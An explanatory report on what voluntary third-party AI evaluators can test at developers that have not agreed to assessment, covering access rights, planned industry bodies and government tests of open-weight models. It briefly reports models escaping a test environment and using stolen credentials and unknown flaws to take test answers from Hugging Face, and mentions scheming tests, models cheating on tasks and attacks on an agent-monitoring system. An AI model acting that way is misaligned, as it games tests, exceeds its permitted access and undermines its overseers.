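# What voluntary third-party AI evaluators can test and monitor at developers that have not agreed to be assessed

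## Who evaluates AI developers, and who has not agreed to be evaluated

In third-party AI evaluation, organisations separate from AI developers test the developers' models and check their safety practices. A developer is the company or group that trains a model and decides who may use or inspect it. Evaluators work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In nearly all cases, the developer consents to the evaluation by inviting the evaluator in, and the two agree on what the evaluator will see.

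Some developers have not agreed to third-party evaluation, and in most places no law requires them to. A voluntary evaluator, meaning one with no legal power to compel cooperation, may still examine whatever such a developer makes public. That can include a chatbot anyone can open, a paid programming interface (API) for sending requests to the model, trained parameters posted for download, and published safety reports. The evaluator has no right to anything else, such as unreleased models, internal test results and incident logs, and can see it only if the developer agrees or if a body with power over the developer, such as a legislature or regulator, backs the request. The developer's terms of service may restrict how the evaluator uses even the public material.

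### What evaluators do, and who they are

An evaluator usually starts from a possible harm and picks a capability that would make it easier, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or giving useful help with a biological weapon. The evaluator then builds tasks that need the capability and runs the model on them, often with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The results are scored against human experts or a threshold fixed in advance. Other tests measure conduct rather than skill, such as whether a model deceives its users or behaves better when the situation looks like a test.

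A smaller body of work is about the developer itself. The evaluator reads the company's account of its own risks, asks for the evidence behind it, and checks whether the promised safeguards exist and work. This takes far more cooperation than sending prompts to a model, because the company holds most of the evidence.

Five organisations account for much of the best-known work:

- METR, a private nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can finish on its own, and reviews developers' claims about risk.
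- Apollo Research, a private organisation that began in London, tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.
- Transluce, a private nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, builds open tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models for serious risks and studies how well their safeguards hold.
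- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for national security risks and works on measurement standards.

The British and American government evaluators, like private ones, began without a legal right to demand a developer's models. British ministers set up their institute in 2023 without statutory powers, and the Commerce Department gave CAISI the job of making voluntary agreements with companies. But government evaluators have colleagues who hold other powers, so a company that turns CAISI away has to consider its wider dealings with the Commerce Department, while one that turns METR away risks bad publicity at most.

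Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, while questions persist about the state of the science and the field's independence. This expansion does not help evaluators who want to assess a company that has not invited any.

### Three ways of not having agreed

In the broad sense, a non-member is a developer that has not joined the body, signed the commitment or made the agreement under which an evaluator works. A developer can be in one of these situations without being in the others.

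A membership body can write rules for its members, require them to report incidents and expel them if they refuse. It has no comparable power over a developer that never joined, though it can publish a standard and point out that the developer has not adopted it.

A developer may also have declined to sign a public commitment that other companies have made, as Microsoft and Amazon have with the White House accord of September 2026. Such a commitment may be only a promise, with no organisation to join and no membership rules to break.

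Finally, a developer may have no agreement with the evaluator that wants to assess it. A company can belong to an industry body and pledge to accept outside audits, yet have no obligation to let METR or Apollo Research assess it, because it has chosen another evaluator.

An evaluator's access to a developer depends mostly on the developer's agreement with that evaluator. A developer's membership of a body helps an evaluator only if the body's rules require members to admit that evaluator, or at least to choose from a list that includes it. A developer's signed pledge to hire an auditor helps whichever auditor it hires. News that a developer has "joined" or "signed" is therefore a poor guide to which evaluators have access, and to what, as the arrangements of 2026 show.

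### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to found the most ambitious of the membership bodies, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* made the outline public on 24 September 2026, citing people familiar with the plan. They said the body would have no government oversight and that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

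OpenAI had already confirmed part of this on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The company said the three companies were developing an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July, Hassabis had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on FINRA, the self-regulator for US stockbrokers.

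In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarizes The Information's reporting for Chinese readers, adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government went further.

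The working group has discussed these functions for SAFA, again following 李:

- supporting third-party tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises require in practice;
- certifying independent auditors and audit organisations;
- setting the standards and benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation at all.

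The group has not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself, or how SAFA and CAISI, which already does some of this work, would divide it. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and want to add evaluations to those it does.

The group expected neither Meta nor many developers of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to join the first round of evaluation. SAFA's standards might apply to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold. But 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the standards as voluntary, and Stan noted that nobody had said what enforcement powers SAFA would have. SAFA could therefore announce that a Meta model had crossed the threshold, but no one has explained how it would get Meta to hand over the model.

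Evaluators can download open-weight models without asking the developer, so the gap matters more for a developer that stays outside SAFA and keeps its best model on its own servers.

Some outsiders do not think SAFA is worth joining. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them and who could take part. Some people in the industry also worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry, and that open-weight developers would find it hardest to get a say in the standards. Such a barrier would also be SAFA's main source of leverage. If customers came to expect its approval, developers that stayed out would be at a disadvantage. That pressure would lead reluctant developers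 to take part, but it would be hardest on small ones.

The list of possible leaders included Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, as a candidate for scientific adviser, although the companies had not formally approached everyone on it. A body that certifies auditors while taking scientific advice from the head of an evaluation organisation would need clear rules on conflicts of interest. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, had been approached about the post of chief executive.

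SAFA had not publicly launched by early December 2026, and its founders had not published a membership list or a rulebook. For now, every developer is outside it, including the three founders.

### A rival body with different members

The Open Secure AI Alliance got going sooner. It launched on 27 July 2026 with roughly two dozen founding members and had more than 120 about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The launch followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI said the models then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take the test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

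The Alliance's first proposal was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme for sharing information about such events. Organisations would confidentially report AI security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The Alliance would analyse the reports, notify those affected and flag recurring failures. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

This overlaps with SAFA's planned incident rules, though the Alliance is a different sort of organisation. Many of its members, including BlackRock, Capital One and Visa, are better known for using AI than for training frontier models. Members contribute mainly security software and, if the scheme goes ahead, incident reports. SAFE would not give outside evaluators access to a developer's unreleased models.

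Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies building SAFA, had not joined the Alliance as of 4 August. Microsoft and Amazon contributed software to the Alliance but are not part of the White House accord, while Nvidia is part of both. A developer may be absent from one of these lists because it dislikes the sponsors or wants to write the rules elsewhere, so its absence is weak evidence that it refuses scrutiny altogether.

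### The White House accord of 29 September 2026

The accord is a commitment with no membership body. President Trump and the leaders of six American companies signed it at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

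Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text of the Trump AI accord, but neither company signed it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The commitments have four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out. Each company should have:

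1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

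The external auditor is the part of the scheme that bears on third-party evaluation, and its role is narrow. It audits the company's own controls and reports to the company's board. None of the four layers includes publication or a role for an evaluator that the company has not hired.

The September text had no dates. Those came on 3 December, after the signers met the administration's AI task force, whose chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the timetable:

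| Date | What each signer has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

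Some rows use softer wording than others. In the White House statement, reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post), the companies agreed to "hire" an auditor by the end of the year but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31, before anyone had examined anything.

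Missing a date carries no penalty either, because the accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding". The signers accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until a legislature does so, a signer that breaks its word faces only embarrassment and perhaps the displeasure of the White House. Microsoft and Amazon do not face these consequences because they promised nothing.

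### Meta, which wants evaluators but not coordination

Meta is the hardest of the six signers to classify. In mid-September Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and several rivals backed the idea, but Zuckerberg did not. He argued on 15 September that competition and liability already give AI companies enough reason to act individually on safety, according to CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). His example was Meta's AI agent, Muse, which the company had held back for several months to work on its safety and security. In a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that Meta had done this without first asking its rivals to do the same.

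李 reported in *扎克伯格拒绝放缓AI，而是呼吁“独立第三方评估* that Zuckerberg called it industry best practice for laboratories to bring in independent evaluators and outside advisers as part of ordinary development.

Two weeks later he was the accord's main author. Semafor and Politico, whose reporting Stan summarises, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. The accord mostly fits Zuckerberg's earlier public position, because each company builds its own controls and hires its own auditor, and no shared authority decides whether the outcome is good enough. But the signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, and Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start".

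Whether Meta counts as a non-member therefore depends on the organisation concerned. Meta has signed the accord, so the White House can at least press it publicly to keep its promise of an auditor by 31 December. SAFA's planners expected to begin without it. For METR, Apollo Research or any other evaluator, Meta is a non-member unless it makes an agreement with that organisation. If Meta hires another firm, that firm will assess its internal controls, and everyone else will have to rely on the products Meta releases and the documents it publishes.

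## The difference between being free to test and having a right to monitor

People who ask whether an evaluator has "monitoring powers" over a developer may mean several things. In 1913, the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld introduced terms for telling these meanings apart. He complained that lawyers used "right" for four different legal positions, and he distinguished them by what each implies for the other party. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his system is widely accepted, though scholars dispute its details.

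### Liberty, claim, power and immunity

| What the evaluator has | What this means for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A liberty to test | It has no claim that the evaluator stop | Running an open-weight model on one's own computer |
| A claim to access | It has a duty to provide the access | A contract that promises the evaluator certain internal logs |
| A power to impose duties | It is exposed to new duties that the evaluator can create | A regulator's binding order to hand over test results |
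| An immunity from retaliation | It has no power to punish the evaluator in certain ways | A statute that bars lawsuits against good-faith researchers |

A liberty to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it. If no law or contract forbids an evaluator to prompt a chatbot, the evaluator may do so, but the developer need not help or keep the chatbot available. Hohfeld gave the example of a shrimp salad whose owners tell a guest that he may eat it if he can, without promising to let him. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and the owners don't wrong him if they hold on to the dish. An evaluator of a public model is in a similar position. The developer can withdraw or change the model overnight, and the evaluator has no grounds for complaint unless this breaches its customer contract. That contract can also remove the liberty, because an evaluator that accepts terms forbidding certain tests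 has a duty not to run them.

A claim is a right in the strict sence, which means that someone else has a matching duty. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of evaluation that depends on such claims, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer on terms agreed beforehand, with close to an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. Working inside a developer does not give evaluators a claim to everything there. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its models came to break into Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

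A power is the ability to change somebody's legal position, for instance by creating a duty. In Hohfeld's example, a traveller who applies properly to an innkeeper and offers to pay puts the innkeeper under a duty to provide a room. An evaluator with a comparable power could create a duty to hand over logs by asking for them. FINRA, the American stockbrokers' self-regulator, has a power of this general kind. According to the legal publication Lawfare, membership of such bodies is mandatory, their rules bind members with the force of law, and a government agency can direct or veto their actions.

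An immunity is protection from somebody else's power. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. The usual remedy is a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and legal action. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want developers and policymakers to offer safe harbours to auditors who follow established best practice.

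In Hohfeld's terms, a developer that promises not to ban researchers keeps its power to close their accounts but takes on a duty not to use it. If it breaks the promise, the researcher has grounds for complaint but still loses the account. A statute that made such bans void would remove that power and so give the researcher an immunity. Neither the promise nor the statute would widen access, since a protected researcher still sees only what the developer has made public.

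An evaluator that faces an unwilling developer usually has the liberty and none of the other three.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against a right to inside access, meaning access to anything the developer has not made public, has four premises:

1. An evaluator has a right to inside access only if the developer has a duty to provide it.
2. A developer comes under such a duty only through its own agreement or through law.
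3. A voluntary evaluator has no legal power of its own to create the duty.
4. A non-member has not agreed to it.

So where no law imposes the duty, a voluntary evaluator has no right to inside access at a non-member.

A right, in the sense of a claim, entails a duty by definition, so anyone who denies the link is using "right" in another sense. People who would suffer from a dangerous model may well have a moral right to have somebody inspect it. That would give the developer a reason to agree and a legislature a reason to act, but it does not give an evaluator access to the developer's systems.

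A subtler reply is that developers should be answerable for what they build. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) analyses answerability in Hohfeld's terms, as exposure to a demand for justification that certain other people have the power to make. Those people have recognised standing, such as a collaborator whose confidential work an AI agent mishandled. An evaluator with no connection to the case would first have to show why it has such standing.

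An evaluator can also have access without having a right to it. A developer may grant access as a favour and withdraw it at any time. OpenAI's programme of free credits for researchers is more formal, but Adan and colleagues found that reapplication is at the company's discretion.

The strongest objection is to the premise about where duties come from. Developers also have obligations to parties such as customers, cloud hosts, insurers and investors, any of which might pass its access on to an evaluator. Suppose a pension fund buys a stake in a developer on condition that it may inspect the safety records and bring its own experts. The fund then appoints an evaluator, who reads the developer's incident logs even though the developer never agreed to deal with that evaluator.

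The objection is right that the evaluator needs no agreement of its own with the developer. But the developer has to open its records only because it promised the fund it would, so the evaluator can see only what the fund may see. If the fund has promised confidentiality, the evaluator will probably have to keep what it learns confidential too. And the fund and the developer can normally change or end the arrangement without asking the evaluator.

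An insurer that makes an audit a condition of cover is in a similar position, except that the developer can usually decline the cover. A cloud host is physically able to let an evaluator read a customer's model weights, since they are stored on its machines, but doing so without permission would ordinarily break its contract with that customer. Hohfeld distinguished the physical ability to do something from the legal power and the liberty to do it.

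The premise therefore holds if "its own agreement" includes agreements with parties other than the evaluator, but the premise about non-members must then change to match. The developer must have made no agreement with anyone that would let the evaluator in. This is hard to establish from outside. Brundage and colleagues note that even the terms on which developers admit assessors are rarely public, and an investor's contract is unlikely to be easier to find.

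A voluntary evaluator, by definition, has no legal power. This definition can include membership bodies, even though they can sometimes create duties for members by changing their rules. Members gave them that power by joining, and it does not apply to anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management, includes every major frontier laboratory except xAI, according to Lawfare, but it has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. SAFA would have no more power over non-members than the Forum does.

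A law can require developers to undergo evaluation without entitling any particular evaluator to carry it out. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. METR, for example, could not use SB 315 to insist on being chosen as the auditor.

Whether a non-member has agreed depends on what the agreement is supposed to cover. xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum, but Elon Musk signed the White House accord and has signalled general support for embedded assessments. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, has signalled similar support. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have gone further and committed their companies to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. These commitments are public promises to evaluators in general, so any particular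 evaluator would still need a contract.

Most developers that have not agreed to be assessed still accept evaluators as ordinary customers. The customer contract entitles an evaluator to send prompts and receive answers for as long as it runs, but not to see the company's incident logs.

### Four hard cases

When a developer that has not agreed to be assessed releases a model's weights, outsiders get much of the access they would otherwise need a contract for. They can inspect the model's internal computations as well as its answers. With enough computing power, an evaluator can run its own copy, which the developer cannot switch off, though the licence may restrict some uses. In a 2025 joint exercise, Singapore's AI safety institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on its own platform in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts.

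A voluntary evaluator is free to test a model but has no right to the training data, the developer's own safety tests or the next version. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on bodies that would check AI tools, calls material about how a developer built a model "upstream information". Only the developer can provide some of this information, such as where the data came from and how the company treated its workers, and developers report little of it.

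An AI legal assistant might send each question to another company's model through an API. If the assistant's maker belongs to a body whose rules require inspection, an evaluator can ask the maker for its instructions to the model, its filters and its complaint records. The rules do not bind the company that supplies the model if that company is not a member. Even the maker may have little evidence to provide, because organisations that deploy AI often do not collect information about what happens in use.

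If the assistant invents a court case, the evaluator can show that the case is fake and that the maker's filters missed it, but may be unable to tell whether the model's training was the cause. The maker can share whatever its supply contract entitles it to share, as the pension fund could. A body might also require its members to buy only from suppliers that accept inspection, which would put commercial pressure on suppliers without obliging them to accept it.

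A developer that dislikes what the evaluators are finding might resign from the body halfway through an assessment. If it owed them access only under the membership rules, and those rules allow immediate resignation, its duty ends when it resigns. Hohfeld noted that an innkeeper could end his exposure to travellers in much the same way, by going out of business.

A separate contract with the evaluator, or a notice period in the rules, could keep the developer's duty to provide access in force. Cutting off access would then be a breach, although a court might award money instead of ordering the developer to restore access, and the model might be obsolete before the case ended. The evaluators would keep what they had learned and would probably still owe a duty of confidentiality.

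Charnock and colleagues recommend that the parties agree on access rights and legal protections in advance, and that a developer give specific reasons whenever it refuses a request. Such terms make it harder for a developer to withdraw unnoticed. It is not yet clear how freely SAFA's members could leave, because its planners had not decided how membership would work when 李 described the plan in September.

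The freedom to test is useless when a developer uses a model only internally, because outsiders cannot prompt or download it. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm without reaching customers, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

METR could examine internal use at Anthropic in March 2026 because Anthropic gave it access. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. If a developer had not agreed to be assessed, METR would have to look for evidence outside the company. The victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face has its own server records and can often share them without the developer's consent. But evaluators can use such records only after something has gone wrong and someone outside the developer has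 noticed.

### Taking part in an evaluation without controlling it

An invited evaluator may still have little say over the evaluation. Adan and colleagues built a framework to examine this problem, which they call PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence. It covers who controls an evaluation, on what terms the evaluator can use the resources, whether those resources are good enough for the purpose, and whether the evaluator can choose, run, publish and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

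The framework distinguishes two kinds of power over an evaluation. Design authority is control over what the evaluation tests and how. It includes setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score it, and the lesser role of contributing tasks or translations under rules that others have set. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs. This control depends largely on whether a provider can withdraw these resources at will. Adan and colleagues therefore treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the funded period, but free credits from a cloud company as only partly so at best.

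The two kinds of authority combine to give four configurations. The researchers applied these to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources.

| Configuration | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes shared | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The African team | Outsiders, or none used | 5 |
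| Constrained independence | The African team | The African team, wholly or partly | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The institute that runs the tests | None; found only in international joint testing |

In the extractive cases, contributors can get little in return. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans for a University of Barcelona study of AI in fetal ultrasound. The paper credits ten people from African institutions as co-authors for collecting images, but records no role for those institutions in the design or analysis. Lack of hardware does not explain this, since the Barcelona team trained its model on a single ordinary graphics card.

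African researchers controlled the design of Uhura, a benchmark that tests models in six African languages. They ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' APIs. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked for OpenAI. The team published independently, but the companies could have ended its access. Adan and colleagues class this as dependent innovation and rate the team's independence as partial.

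Only two projects reached high independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda had a grant that paid for its computing, and the South African team behind SAfriSenti, a collection of labelled tweets, used university machines and cloud services that it paid for itself. Both controlled their design and infrastructure, though Sunbird was limited by money and SAfriSenti by its reliance on volunteers. No project that controlled only its design got above partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical finding.

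To see whether scarce resources in Africa were the whole explanation, the researchers then studied the international network of AI safety institutes, whose members are mostly wealthy. They coded the role of all ten member institutes in three joint testing exercises that the network held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented model run in any of the three, so national income cannot be the only cause. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 but has no recorded role in designing them.

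Kenya's role grew between the exercises, but it gained no more control over the infrastructure. In February 2025 its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In July they wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring framework. There is no record that Kenya could have rerun the tests or continued them alone.

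The scoring was also least reliable where participants had the least control over it. Automated scorers in the July exercise disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories did worst on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan reviewers were well placed to catch the Kiswahili mistakes but did not control the scorers. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of authority caused the errors. They worked from published documents, which may omit some of what participants did, and could not tell from them whether Kenya or Canada chose a limited role.

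The researchers plan to apply PAAI to third-party evaluators in high-income countries but have not yet done so. The visit to OpenAI suggests what they might find. METR and Redwood Research were able to analyse evidence that no outsider would otherwise have seen, but OpenAI kept control of the model and the infrastructure. An evaluator that downloads a non-member's open-weight model and runs it on its own machines sees far less of the company, but it can choose the tests, repeat them next year and publish the results without asking for access again.

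## Testing a released model without the developer's agreement

Many of the models that evaluators test without the developer's agreement come from China, where developers release many models but publish little about their safety. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results out by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models in private, but outsiders who want to know how the rest behave have to test them themselves.

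Evaluators can download a model's weights, buy access to the developer's API, or pay to use a copy that a cloud company hosts. Some models are available in all three ways. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, noted that the weights were on Hugging Face, that Moonshot was selling access through its own API, and that hosts such as Baseten and Fireworks were offering copies.

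| Route | What the evaluator can test | Main cost | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Answers, internal computations and the effects of retraining, all without the developer's server-side filters | Chips and engineers' time | Nobody remotely, although a cloud company can end the rental of its chips |
| Developer's API | The product as customers get it, filters included | A price per token | The developer |
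| Third-party host | Answers from an open-weight model, usually without the developer's filters | A price per token | The host, though another host may offer the same model |

### How each route works

An evaluator that downloads a model first records a checksum, a short code computed from the files that changes if the files do. It then loads the weights onto graphics chips. K2 Thinking took up about 594 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. If such a server rents for $24 an hour, a week of testing costs about $4,000. Newer models can be much larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than that server can hold.

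The evaluator next checks that its copy works as the developer intended, because a wrong setting can make a capable model look weak. A common check is to rerun a benchmark for which the developer has published scores and see whether the results match. After this check, the evaluator connects the model to its tools and runs the evaluation tasks. It can also run tests that no API customer can, such as retraining the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed.

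Testing through the developer's API takes much less work. The evaluator opens an account, accepts terms of use that may restrict testing, and pays for the tokens (units of text) that the model reads and writes. It has to log the model version, date and settings with every answer, since the developer may change the model later. The developer also receives every prompt, which is a problem if the test questions are secret.

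A third-party host spares the evaluator the hardware, but the evaluator then has to trust the host to run the model properly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps for an open-weight model:

1. Find a host that runs the model stably and correctly and keeps no record of the requests, which METR needs for its private tasks.
2. Try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it.
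3. Run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, about 1,000 runs in all.
4. Look for runs in which the model cheated, have several people review them, and correct the scores.

The runs could finish in a day if nothing broke, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Model usage can be a small part of the total cost. METR's published data for its 2025 tests list usage costs of about $190 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and $70 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with $3,256 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

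### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi models

CAISI, the American government evaluator, has tested Chinese models repeatedly since its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. That November it tested K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks and found only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also measured censorship by asking politically sensitive questions in four languages. K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

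CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how much an evaluator can do with a model's weights alone. CAISI ran the model on cloud-based H200 and B200 chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on a set of graduate-level science questions to rule out configuration errors. It then tested the model on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to these benchmarks beforehand, so it could not choose them to suit a conclusion.

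To combine the scores, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. On its scale, an increase of 200 points in capability triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's estimated odds of solving any given task are about twelve times V4 Pro's.

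DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on public mathematics contests, scoring 96% or 97% on each, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language. DeepSeek may have chosen flattering benchmarks, or public questions may have been in the model's training data. CAISI's results do not show which explanation is right, but either is a reason for evaluators to use secret questions. CAISI could use such questions without sending them to DeepSeek because it ran the weights itself.

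CAISI is an American agency reporting on America's main competitor, so a second opinion is useful. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model's hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. There V4 Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. So the British results also put V4 Pro months behind the frontier, though the size of the gap depended on the test.

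AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking at the time of its tests, four to seven months behind the best closed models. It estimated that one run through the simulated network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual bill may have differed. It also made no special effort to improve their performance, so it thinks their scores are slightly too low.

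Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The evaluators gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and asked it to build working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and got to step 17 on average.

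The institutes tested K3 less thoroughly than V4 Pro. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on the V8 tasks alone.

Neither institute reports any help from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai in these evaluations. They needed none for models with public weights. It is less clear whether they needed help with K3, because they did not explain who hosted the model for them or on what terms.

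### Private evaluators

In its *Evaluation reports* list, METR labels its tests of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models "No company involvement" and its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models "Partnership". In *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), METR stated that it had no affiliation with DeepSeek and used a copy of the model hosted by a third party.

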